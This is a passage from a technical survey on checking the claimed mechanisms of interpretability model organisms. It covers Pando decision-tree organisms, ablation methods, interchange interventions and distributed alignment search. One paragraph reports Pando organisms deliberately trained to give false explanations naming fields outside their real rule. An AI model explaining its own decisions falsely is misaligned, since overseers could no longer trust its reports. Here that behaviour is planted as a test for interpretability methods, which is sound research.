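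The suite also doesn't rule out some rival mechanisms. Wang and colleagues say the two sets differ only in whether the trigger appears, but they drew the 50 questions in each set at random from separate pools, so a question in one set may have no counterpart in the other that is identical except for the trigger. They also define "young" as an age of 19, 23 or 28. An organism that had learned these three numbers would score as well as one that had learned to treat young patients differently. Questions about patients aged 21 and 25 would distinguish the two.

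They handled another possible shortcut better. Few exam questions state a patient's race, so they had to add it. If they had added it only to the questions with the trigger, an organism could have learned to respond to any mention of race. They also added a non-Asian race, such as Caucasian, to the other questions, so an organism that used that shortcut would have a higher r_c.

### Pando

Organisms with an exact written rule can be tested much more thoroughly on their behaviour. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 organisms to follow hidden decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about the input, each leading to another question or to an answer. The organisms make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten fields including its colour, price and horsepower. Each tree uses one to four fields, and the number of fields is its depth.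 For each tree, Zhong and colleagues finetuned a separate copy of Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small language model, on 100,000 examples.

Fidelity was the share of 2,000 new inputs on which the organism's answer matched the tree's. An organism had to exceed 95%, and any that fell short were discarded and retrained. With the standard training, about 88% to 92% of organisms passed.

The training examples used about 1,000 different wordings, and the test used one that did not appear in training, so an organism couldn't pass by memorising sentence patterns. Zhong and colleagues also tested which fields mattered to each organism. They changed one field 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and counted that field as relevant if the output changed more than 1% of the time. This large-scale minimal-pair test would expose an organism that relied noticeably on a field outside its tree. They report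 that the test recovered the fields in the planted trees.

Smaller deviations could still go undetected. Suppose the rule is to buy any car priced at $52,500 or less, but the organism's actual limit is $48,500. Prices in Pando are spread evenly between $5,000 and $100,000, so the two limits lead to different decisions for only 4.2% of cars, and the organism would usually pass. Testing a few cars priced between the two limits would reveal the error. The 2,000 inputs are enough to measure the overall error rate precisely, but few of them fall near any particular boundary.

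A planted tree can also behave like a simpler rule. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the car-buying organisms and found that for 10 of the 20 trees of depth two, a rule based on a single field gave the same answers as the tree on all 100 inputs they checked. The same was true of 2 of the 20 trees of depth three and none of depth four.

This follows from how Zhong and colleagues generated the trees. A tree of depth two has four endpoints, each covering about a quarter of the inputs. They required between 40% and 60% of answers to be "yes", so exactly two endpoints must be "yes", and there are six ways to choose them. Two of the six make the second field irrelevant. Another two make the first field irrelevant if both branches divide the second field at the same point. Between a third and two-thirds of such trees should therefore need only one field.

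An organism that ignores the irrelevant field in a tree like this still follows the rule perfectly, so no behavioural test could show a deviation. A benchmark that scored methods against all the fields in the tree would penalise a method for correctly reporting that the organism ignores one. Zhong and colleagues mostly avoid this by scoring against the fields that affected the organism's output when they were changed one at a time. But the label "depth two" can still overstate how complicated the organism is.

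Pando also shows how little a few random inputs can reveal. As a baseline, Zhong and colleagues used a program to generate 200,000 candidate trees and keep those that matched an organism's answers on ten random inputs. They then predicted the organism's answers to new inputs by taking a vote among the remaining trees. For organisms that had not been trained to explain their decisions, the vote was right 97.3% of the time at depth one but only 58.2% at depth four, where guessing would score about 50%. Many rival trees matched all ten answers but often gave wrong answers on other inputs. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the investigator choose each new input based on earlier answers, because random inputs often miss informative branches of deeper trees.

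Asking an organism to explain itself cannot replace these tests. Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the organisms to give false explanations that named only fields outside the real rule. A language model given ten of an organism's decisions predicted 75.0% of the organism's other decisions correctly. When the model was also given the false explanations, its accuracy fell to 73.1%.

### Where behavioural tests stop

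Zhong and colleagues explicitly don't claim that their organisms store decision trees internally. Their tests support a claim about which fields affect the answer and how. That is enough for Pando, which scores methods on how well they predict behaviour.

As with the Italian-food models, Pando organisms that match in behaviour can still differ in how well an interpretability method works on them. Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 Pando organisms with a different training method but the same rules and 95% requirement. The original organisms had averaged 85.7% of the base model's chat quality, and retraining recovered much of the loss. Where general knowledge and chat quality improved most, an interpretability method that translates activations into words also tended to become better at helping an investigator recover the rule. This is only a correlation. Both versions had passed the same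 behavioural test, so the test did not reveal any difference between them.

Sometimes even a complete behavioural test is not enough. In the a, b, c example, no input separates the two mechanisms. Choosing the simpler one wouldn't settle the question, because training doesn't have to find the mechanism that looks simplest to a person, as the network that added numbers with waves demonstrates. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) points out that arbitrarily complex explanations can fit the data if accuracy is the only criterion, and that researchers usually deal with this by penalising complexity. In the a, b, c example, a penalty would favour the intended mechanism, which uses two logical operations where the rival uses three, but the network could still have learned the rival. To find out whether it computes h, the designer has to intervene on its components.

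## Ablation checks on the claimed components

Ablation is the simplest way to intervene on a network's components. A researcher overwrites one or more activations with a value that doesn't depend on the current input, then compares the output with the normal one. Jonas and Kording's transistor removals show that this method can mislead, but a designer checking a label has more information than they did, because the label implies which outputs should change and what they should change to.

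### Necessity, sufficiency and non-interference

| Check | What the researcher ablates | Expected result | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The claimed circuit, then each of its components alone | Outputs change as the label predicts | The label includes a component that the behaviour doesn't need |
| Sufficiency | Everything outside the circuit, all at once | Outputs stay the same | The label leaves out a component that the behaviour needs |
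| Non-interference | Components outside the circuit, one or a few at a time | Outputs stay the same | A component outside the circuit influences the output |

If a label lists ten components but only nine contribute to the behaviour, ablating all ten together still destroys the behaviour. Only ablating the idle component by itself reveals the mistake.

A label can pass the sufficiency check and fail the non-interference check, or the reverse. Suppose two components outside the circuit push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so the label passes the sufficiency check, but removing only one changes the output, so it fails the non-interference check. If the two components have the same effect and either one is enough to produce it, only removing both changes the output, so the label passes non-interference and fails sufficiency. The organism's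 strict IIA is the share of interventions outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. The second penalty in Gupta and colleagues' training should raise it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* scores sufficiency as the network's performance with everything outside the circuit ablated, divided by its normal performance. Necessity is one minus the same fraction with the circuit itself ablated. Neither score allows for guessing. In the a, b, c example, a network that always outputs 1 is right on five of the eight inputs, so a useless circuit could score 62.5% on sufficiency. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a formula that corrects for this:

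faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average performance, M is the whole network, C is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. Completeness is the same fraction with the circuit ablated and the rest intact. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

Circuits found in ordinary language models typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. That may be enough for a first account of an opaque network, but it is too low for ground truth, because a benchmark would then penalize methods for finding the part of the mechanism that the circuit leaves out.

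### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation replaces the component's activation with zeros, which removes everything the component contributes, including anything that is the same on every input. In the a, b, c example, h is always 0 or 1, so the next step already receives a zero on most inputs. But in a trained network, zero has no special meaning. If a neuron represented false as 3 and true as 4, the next layer would never have received a zero before, and its response could be almost anything.

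Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over a set of reference inputs, sometimes computed separately for each position in the text. This removes only what varies across the reference inputs, so the choice of inputs partly determines the result. The average is usually closer to normal activations than zero is, but it can still be a value that no input produces, such as the average of 0.25 for h over the eight inputs.

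Resample ablation replaces the component's activation with the one from a run on a second input, as in the France and Italy example. The component therefore has a value that it takes on some input, although its combination with the other activations may be new. Resampling also adds information about the second input to the run, so it can push the output towards the second input's answer. One pair of inputs is weak evidence, so the researcher has to repeat the test with many pairs.

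The methods' results differ most for constants. Suppose the output neuron in the example fires when h + c + u is greater than 1, where neuron u always outputs 0.6. Zeroing u changes four of the eight outputs, while mean and resample ablation change none. Whether u belongs in the circuit depends on whether the designer's claim covers constants.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method, even in a network compiled with Tracr. The network calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its edges tells an attention head the characters' positions, which are the same for every input, so resampling the edge has no effect but zeroing it does. Earlier researchers had included that edge in the true circuit, then tested three circuit-finding methods that relied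 on resampling, none of which fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues relabelled the circuit to include only the edges that matter under resampling and made all three methods work on edges. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly. The description of a compiled organism's true circuit should therefore state which ablation method it assumes.

Resampling from inputs in the stated domain is the best default for testing a claim about variables such as h, with mean ablation as a second check. Zero ablation is appropriate when the claim includes the constant parts of the computation.

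### The pattern of damage in the a, b, c example

Suppose the designer labels one neuron as the site of h. If the label is right, the output neuron fires when h + c > 0.5. If the network learned the rival mechanism instead, the labeled neuron holds g, and the output neuron fires when g + k > 1.5.

| Ablation of the neuron | Outputs that change if it holds h | Outputs that change if it holds g |
|---|---|---|
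| Zero | 1 of 8: a=1, b=1, c=0 goes from 1 to 0 | 5 of 8: every 1 becomes 0 |
| Mean | 1 of 8: a=1, b=1, c=0 goes from 1 to 0 | 1 of 8: a=0, b=1, c=0 goes from 0 to 1 |
| Resample, all 64 pairs of inputs | 12 of 64, never when c is 1 | 16 of 64, including 8 when c is 1 |

Ablation damages the behaviour in every cell of the table, so the presence of damage can't distinguish the two mechanisms. The amount of damage is also misleading. With zero ablation, the necessity score is 12.5% for the neuron that holds h and 62.5% for the one that holds g, so a designer who required at least 50% would reject the correct label and accept the wrong one. With mean ablation, the two scores are the same.

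The designer should instead compare each output with the label's prediction. Setting h to 0 in the high-level model makes the output equal to c on every input. After zero ablation, a network that holds h at this site matches that prediction on all eight inputs, while a network that holds g matches it on only four. With resampling, h is ruled out if the output changes on even one input where c is 1.

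A wrong label can also come close to passing the sufficiency check. If the network implements the rival mechanism, the neuron that holds k is outside the claimed circuit. Fixing that neuron at its average activation of 0.75 leaves seven of the eight outputs unchanged. The label would therefore pass at a threshold of 85% agreement, even though zeroing the same neuron changes five outputs.

The same approach works in language models when the label predicts a specific result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined attention heads thought to add the extra one in off-by-one addition, where the examples in the prompt show every sum as one too high. Ablating the heads reduced off-by-one answers to 0% and raised correct sums to 100%. Zero ablation, mean ablation and a third method tailored to each prompt all gave this result. If ablation had just broken the network, it would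 probably not have answered every sum correctly.

### Why faithfulness scores change with the method

The standard example is a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure this by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's, where logits are the raw scores a language model gives to possible next words. "Interpretability in the Wild" reported in 2023 that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. That result came from mean ablation of whole components at specific positions in the sentence.

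Miller and colleagues changed these choices one at a time. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, lower when ablating every position than when ablating specific ones, and higher when ablating edges than when ablating whole components. Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts, instead of dividing one average by the other, also raised the score substantially. Even with the method fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points, so the circuit failed to explain many prompts despite a good average.

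The choice of ablation method can change a circuit's score and even reverse the ranking of two circuits. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the same IOI circuit at 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.644 with resampling, and 0.906 when they replaced the missing activations with constants optimized to match the full model. On a second task, completing Python documentation, a manually discovered circuit beat an automatically discovered one with mean ablation (1.017 to 0.651) but lost to it with resampling (0.765 to 0.842).

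Zhang and colleagues also tested the IOI circuit separately on prompts where GPT-2 chooses the wrong name. With mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. There were only two names to choose from, so the circuit gave the correct answer on most of the model's mistakes. In a new set of prompts, restoring 63 of the omitted components, each an attention head at a particular position, raised agreement on mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 points. The omitted heads had therefore been influencing the output, but the model made only 225 mistakes on the 26,000 new prompts, too few to have much effect on an average.

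A designer should compare the ablated network's outputs with the original organism's, not with the correct answers, and report agreement separately for the inputs the organism gets wrong. A Pando organism can be wrong on up to 5% of inputs, so as many as 100 of its 2,000 test inputs could reveal components missing from the label.

Mean ablation can make a circuit look better than it is. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that this is unlikely, because unusual activations should hurt performance far more often than they help. But two of the automatically discovered IOI circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 1.167 and 1.486 with mean ablation, against 0.887 and 1.002 with resampling. With mean ablation, both circuits favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did, perhaps because ablation had removed components that work against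 it. A pass mark for faithfulness therefore needs an upper limit as well as a lower one.

### Backup components and redundant copies

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's answer, with every later layer held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. They used resample ablation, with activations from 15 other prompts.

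McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. It should be at least as large, because losing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. But when they ablated the attention heads in one layer, those in a later layer often contributed more than usual, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating an attention layer that adds 10 to the logit would lower it by only 3.

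Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation when they ablated single attention heads on general text. It was partial and erratic, and on some words it exceeded the loss. They attributed roughly 30% of it to normalization, a step that rescales a network's activations to a standard size. Removing a head usually shrinks the activations' overall size, and the rescaling then enlarges what is left. For one head, where normalization was the only possible cause, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct word even though the head had supported that word. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the rescaling factor at its normal value.

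They also argue that compensation is less of a problem for finding circuits, because researchers only need to know whether a component matters, and partial compensation rarely hides that. Partial compensation is a bigger problem for a designer whose label predicts exact outputs.

The a, b, c example shows how to detect compensation. Suppose the network has a second neuron that can stand in for the one that holds h. The second neuron could be a copy that always also holds h, or a backup that fires only when a and b are both 1 and the first neuron is 0. The output is 1 if either neuron fires or c is 1.

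| Network | Outputs changed by zeroing the first neuron | The same, with the second neuron held at its normal value | Outputs changed by zeroing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron holds h | 1 of 8 | No second neuron | No second neuron |
| A second neuron is a copy | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| A second neuron is a backup | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Whether the second neuron is a backup or a copy, zeroing the first suggests that the first does nothing. Holding the second at its normal value reveals a backup, and zeroing both reveals a copy. Resampling shows a sign of the problem in both cases, because copying a 1 into the first neuron still turns the output on. Six of the 64 pairs change the output, half the number expected from the label.

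In a large network, the designer can't test every combination of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Instead, the designer can look for every component whose activation tracks h and ablate them all together.

Later components can compensate for an ablation without being backups. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds 1 to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3, which is the first component's correct net effect. The designer can distinguish this case from a backup by checking the later component in a normal run, where a backup contributes little but a cancelling component already opposes the first one's effect.

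This kind of cancelling may be common in organisms made from language models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions during normal runs in five of seven model families. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. The five families include Llama 3, the starting point for Wang and colleagues' clinical organisms, but not GPT-2. An organism built on Llama 3 can therefore show compensation unrelated to its planted behaviour.

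### Components that every task needs

A component can also pass the necessity check because the network can do very little without it. In Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study, for example, some transistors were necessary for all three games.

The usual control is to ablate a random set of components of the same size and type. Suppose an organism shows its behaviour on 90% of inputs, 30% after the designer ablates the circuit, and 75% after ablating a random set. Only the 45-point difference between the last two figures counts as evidence for the circuit. This test is easy to pass, however. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit ranked above all of its random sets.

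Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, used a harder control, the circuit for a different task. They used two automatic methods to find circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five language models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a matched random set. But ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one method and 5.4 for the other. The circuits shared many of the same MLP layers, which seem important for almost everything.

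Smaller components gave more specific results. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons, ablating a task's own circuit damaged performance on that task far more than ablating another task's circuit. But the neurons varied greatly between examples, and those that recurred in at least half the examples typically made up less than 5% of any single example's circuit. These results suggest that a label consisting mostly of whole MLP layers could pass a necessity check without identifying anything specific to the behaviour. They don't measure how often designers' labels are wrong, because the circuits were found by automatic methods in ordinary models.

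*Understanding AI from the Inside* measures specificity as the effect of an ablation on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. Suppose an ablation reduces the Italian-food organism's Italian recommendations by 60 points and its general-knowledge accuracy by 50. Its specificity is 60/110, or about 55%, barely above the 50% that equal damage to both would give. If general knowledge fell by only 2 points, specificity would be about 97%. The designer should also check for unreadable responses, as with the clinical organisms. If the label is right, the ablated organism should still suggest dinners and recommend Italian dishes about as often as the original model does.

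## Interchange interventions on the claimed variables

Ablation shows which outputs depend on a component. Labeling the component with a variable, such as h, also implies that it holds that variable and that the rest of the network uses it as h. An interchange intervention tests this with the same operation as resample ablation, but the designer also makes the swap in the high-level model, which gives the expected output for every run.

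### The procedure

1. Choose a base input and a source input from the stated domain.
2. Run the network on the source and record the activation of the component that supposedly holds the variable.
3. Run the network on the base, overwrite the component with the recorded activation, and let the later layers run normally.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model: compute the variable on the source, give it that value in a run on the base, and work out the output.
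5. Compare the two outputs, then repeat with other pairs.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The claim is that the network first computes x + y, stores the sum at a known location, and then adds z. The base input (1, 2, 3) normally gives 6, and the first two digits of the source input (4, 5, 6) add to 9. If the claim is right, copying the activation at that location from the source run into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 15 would suggest that the location carries the source's whole answer, and an output of 6 would suggest that the network doesn't use the location.

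Geiger and colleagues based the method on the theory of causal abstraction. A high-level model is a causal abstraction of a network if every intervention on its variables has a counterpart in the network with the same effect. Trained networks rarely meet this standard on every pair, so researchers report IIA, the share of swaps that agree. For one variable it is

IIA = (1/|X|²) Σ_b Σ_s [N(b; C ← s) = H(b; V ← s)]

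Here X is the set of inputs, |X| is its size, b is the base and s is the source. N(b; C ← s) is the network's output on b when component C's activation is set to the one it has on s. H(b; V ← s) is the high-level model's output on b when variable V is set to the value it has on s. The square bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. The definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also allows several variables to be swapped at once, each from its own source.

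### All 64 pairs in the a, b, c example

With eight possible bases and eight possible sources, the example has 64 pairs. For each pair, the high-level model's predicted output is the source's h OR the base's c. The table compares this prediction with what the network would do under different assumptions about what the neuron labelled h holds.

| What the neuron holds | Matches on all 64 pairs | On the 12 pairs where the output should change | On the 52 pairs where it should stay the same |
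|---|---|---|---|
| h (the intended mechanism) | 64 (100%) | 12 | 52 |
| g (the rival mechanism) | 44 (69%) | 4 | 40 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 52 (81%) | 0 | 52 |
| The final answer | 40 (63%) | 9 | 31 |

An inert neuron scores 81%, well above the neuron that holds g, so a designer with a pass mark of 80% would certify a component that does nothing. It scores this well because most swaps shouldn't change the output. In 32 pairs the base already has c = 1, and in another 20 the base and source have the same h. The swap should change the output in the remaining 12 pairs, and the inert neuron scores zero on those. Geiger and colleagues (2021) called such pairs "impactful" and required at least one in every set of inputs on which they claimed a match.

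The other 52 pairs, where nothing should change, are still needed to detect a component that holds the final answer. Such a component gets 9 of the 12 informative pairs right, because copying the source's answer often happens to give the predicted output, but it fails on 21 of the 52. A designer can easily run into this problem in the rival network by picking too large a site. Together g and k determine the output, so copying both has the same effect as copying the answer. The designer should therefore report the two kinds of pair separately.

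An overall IIA also needs a baseline. The natural one is the inert component's score, which is the share of pairs on which the output should stay the same. This baseline varies a lot between tasks. In the three-digit addition example, two random pairs of digits have the same sum only 6.7% of the time, so an inert location would score 6.7% and an IIA of 81% would be impressive. The baseline can be adjusted for by computing (IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline), which gives 1 for h, 0 for the inert neuron and about −0.67 for g.

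When a domain is too large to test completely, drawing pairs at random wastes most of the runs. If 19% of pairs are informative, as here, the designer needs about 1,600 random pairs to get 300 informative ones. Constructing the informative pairs needs fewer runs, and here that means choosing bases with c = 0 and sources with a different h. Pairs that share inputs aren't independent. Geiger and colleagues (2021) formed a million ordered pairs from 1,000 examples, and in a design like that a single odd input can affect almost 2,000 pairs. Palumbo and colleagues put confidence intervals on their error rates by treating each test input as a separate trial. A designer who wants to do the same for IIA should use fresh inputs for every pair.

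IIA covers only the components that the label assigns to variables, and strict IIA covers the rest.

### Fixed sites and searched sites

If the designer assigned h to a particular neuron when building the organism, that neuron is the site to test. But training on behaviour alone doesn't assign variables to neurons. A variable may be spread over several neurons, and swapping any one of them may then fail to produce the predicted output.

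In an example from Geiger and colleagues (2023), a network computes p AND q with two neurons, the first holding 0.94p − 0.34q and the second 0.34p + 0.94q. It outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose the designer labels the first neuron as p and swaps its value from the source p = 1, q = 1 into the base p = 0, q = 1. The high-level model predicts "true". The neuron's value rises from −0.34 to 0.60, but the sum is only 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". The network represents p as the combination 0.94 × (first neuron) + 0.34 × (second neuron), which works out to p. Swapping along that direction raises the sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

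In this example, someone can find the direction by inspecting the weights. For larger networks, Geiger and colleagues (2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. Gradient descent then adjusts a rotation of the layer's activations until swaps in the rotated coordinates have the effects that the high-level model predicts. The network's weights stay fixed.

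One test of DAS used a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The intended mechanism computes whether each pair matches, then compares the results. In a first layer of 16 neurons, DAS found directions with an IIA of 100%, whereas a brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached only 60%. DAS did not succeed with every mechanism that gives the right answers. A high-level model whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object also solves the task, but its IIA in the same layer was 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

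### Holding a variable or holding its inputs

Even 100% agreement with the predictions can be ambiguous. Suppose the component labelled h stores a and b separately, and the network combines them only later. Copying the whole component copies both values, so the network computes the source's (a AND b) OR the base's c. This matches the prediction on all 64 pairs, although the component never stored h.

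Geiger and colleagues (2023) found a case like this in BERT, which they had finetuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Using DAS, they found a part of one layer that matched the variable "the first word implies the second" with an IIA of 100%. They then searched inside that part and found a smaller one that held the identity of one word, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. They concluded that BERT was storing the two words there rather than the relation between them. When they ran the same test on the object-matching network, the IIA stayed at about 50%, so that network did appear to store the relation.

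The a, b, c example gives a simple version of this test. Take the base a=0, b=1, c=0 and the source a=1, b=0, c=0. Both have h = 0, so if the component holds only h, swapping in any part of it from the source should leave the output at 0. If the component stores a and b separately, swapping in just the part that holds a gives a = b = 1, and the output becomes 1. A designer who labels a site as holding an already computed relation should also search that site for the relation's inputs.

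### Held-out pairs and control networks

A searched site needs two precautions that a fixed site doesn't. The first is to test on inputs that the search never used, because a rotation has enough parameters to fit the peculiarities of its training pairs. The figures above for the object-matching network and for BERT are probably somewhat too high, because they come from training pairs and are the best of three searches.

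The second precaution is a control network known to lack the mechanism. Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the object-matching task. The search couldn't raise the IIA when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because a wide random layer contains many accidental directions to choose from.

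The problem gets much worse if the search can use more than rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network. This raised IIA on the object-matching task above 80% in a network with random weights. On the IOI task, IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task, whereas with a rotation it came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. The researchers measured the reversible network's scores on held-out pairs, so the first precaution would not have caught the problem.

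The a, b, c example suggests why this happens. In the rival network, g and k don't determine h, so even the most flexible search at that layer can't match more than 52 of the 64 pairs, which is the inert neuron's score. But most real layers keep nearly all the information about the input, even with random weights. From such a layer, a flexible enough map can compute a AND b and convert the result into whatever activation makes the later layers produce the predicted answer. As with the translation functions in Palumbo and colleagues' conditions, the map then performs the computation that the label attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues also prove a general result about unrestricted maps, which a later section covers.

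*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of control for interpretability in general. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity using a standard analysis. The paper proposes running the full analysis on the same architecture with random weights, and comparing the trained network's result with that baseline instead of with chance. It also suggests controls for narrower questions, such as randomising only one block of layers or using a partly trained version of the network.

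A network with random weights is a fairly easy control for a model organism to beat, because such a network usually can't perform the behaviour. A harder control is a network with the same behaviour and a rival mechanism, such as the network that computes g and k. If the organism was made from a language model, the original model is also worth testing. The designer should run the same search on each control, with the same number of dimensions and training pairs. If the search scores about as well on a control as on the organism, the score is not evidence for the label.

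### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argue that a swap along a direction can give the predicted output without changing anything the network normally uses. Their simplest example has three hidden neurons. Given a number x, the first and third neurons hold x, and the second always holds 0. The output is 0 × (first) + 2 × (second) + 1 × (third), so the network returns x.

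The third neuron carries the signal. The first is disconnected, since it varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second is dormant, since it stays at 0 for every input, although changing it would change the output. With the base x = 1 and the source x = 5, swapping along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally changes the base's activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had changed x to 5. The disconnected neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, and the swap adds part of that difference to the dormant neuron. The swap produces the source's output for every pair of numbers, so the direction has an IIA of 100%, even on held-out pairs.

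Makelov and colleagues looked for the same illusion in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The variable was whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence, and swapping its value should make the model choose the wrong name. They used DAS to find one direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and another in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The MLP layer was a likely place for the illusion because it compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect on anything later.

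| What they swapped | Share of the logit difference removed | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

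Swapping activations along a single direction in the MLP layer removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, although swapping the whole layer's activations slightly increased that preference. Most of the effect disappeared after removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output. The residual-stream direction passed both comparisons. These tests used names, objects and sentence templates that the search had not used, so overfitting doesn't explain the results. Even with the MLP layer's weights replaced by random ones, a search still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original. This is hard to reconcile with the layer having stored the name's position in the original direction.

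### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see these results as discoveries about how networks spread information over many neurons. The three-neuron network shows why it is hard to say which direction is the real one. It computes x, but can also be read as computing x − x + x, which contains more than one copy of the signal. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this toy network, because rotating the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one. But they argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, which makes that reading less natural.

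Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for the illusion rejects good directions. They apply it to the third neuron in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they remove the part of that direction that has no effect on the output, a swap from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the faithful neuron looks like an illusion.

This calculation depends on a choice of scale. Removing part of a direction makes it shorter, and Wu and colleagues use the shortened version. Makelov and colleagues swap along the subspace that the remaining part spans, which amounts to restoring its original length. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that this rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in the toy network it brings the output back to 5, both for this direction and for the illusory one, so the test flags neither. With only one output, whatever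 remains after removing the disconnected part is always the direction that the output reads, and a swap along it transfers the whole answer. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test is reliable. The more general warning still holds, because the activations that inputs produce need not line up neatly with the directions that later layers read.

Their objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they take to mean that the search failed. The larger figure, 46.7%, can mislead because it measures a relative change in the model's preference. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half of the preference but doesn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that several components often contribute to one signal and that three with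 this much effect would together change the answer.

Makelov and colleagues also found directions that reliably changed a model's answers about facts, such as making it say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. These directions lost their effect when the disconnected part was removed. But each direction was trained on only one pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may match only a trivial high-level model, "return the source's answer", and would probably not work for any other fact.

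So neither side reports an illusory direction in a real language model that scores a high IIA on held-out pairs. A reasonable IIA threshold would have rejected the MLP direction. The three-neuron network still proves that an illusory direction can score perfectly, and a benchmark for locating variables would then have the wrong location as its ground truth. Makelov and colleagues' two comparisons take little enough compute to run on any direction found by search. If swapping the whole component has no effect, or if the direction's effect vanishes without its disconnected part, the designer shouldn't use the direction as a label. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can pass information around the site.

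A low score can also occur when the variable is present. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, the combined output of the attention heads in one layer had an IIA of about 48%, but each head on its own scored 0%. The position of the name was spread over many heads, so a designer who tested them one at a time would have wrongly concluded that the layer didn't carry it.

### Causal scrubbing

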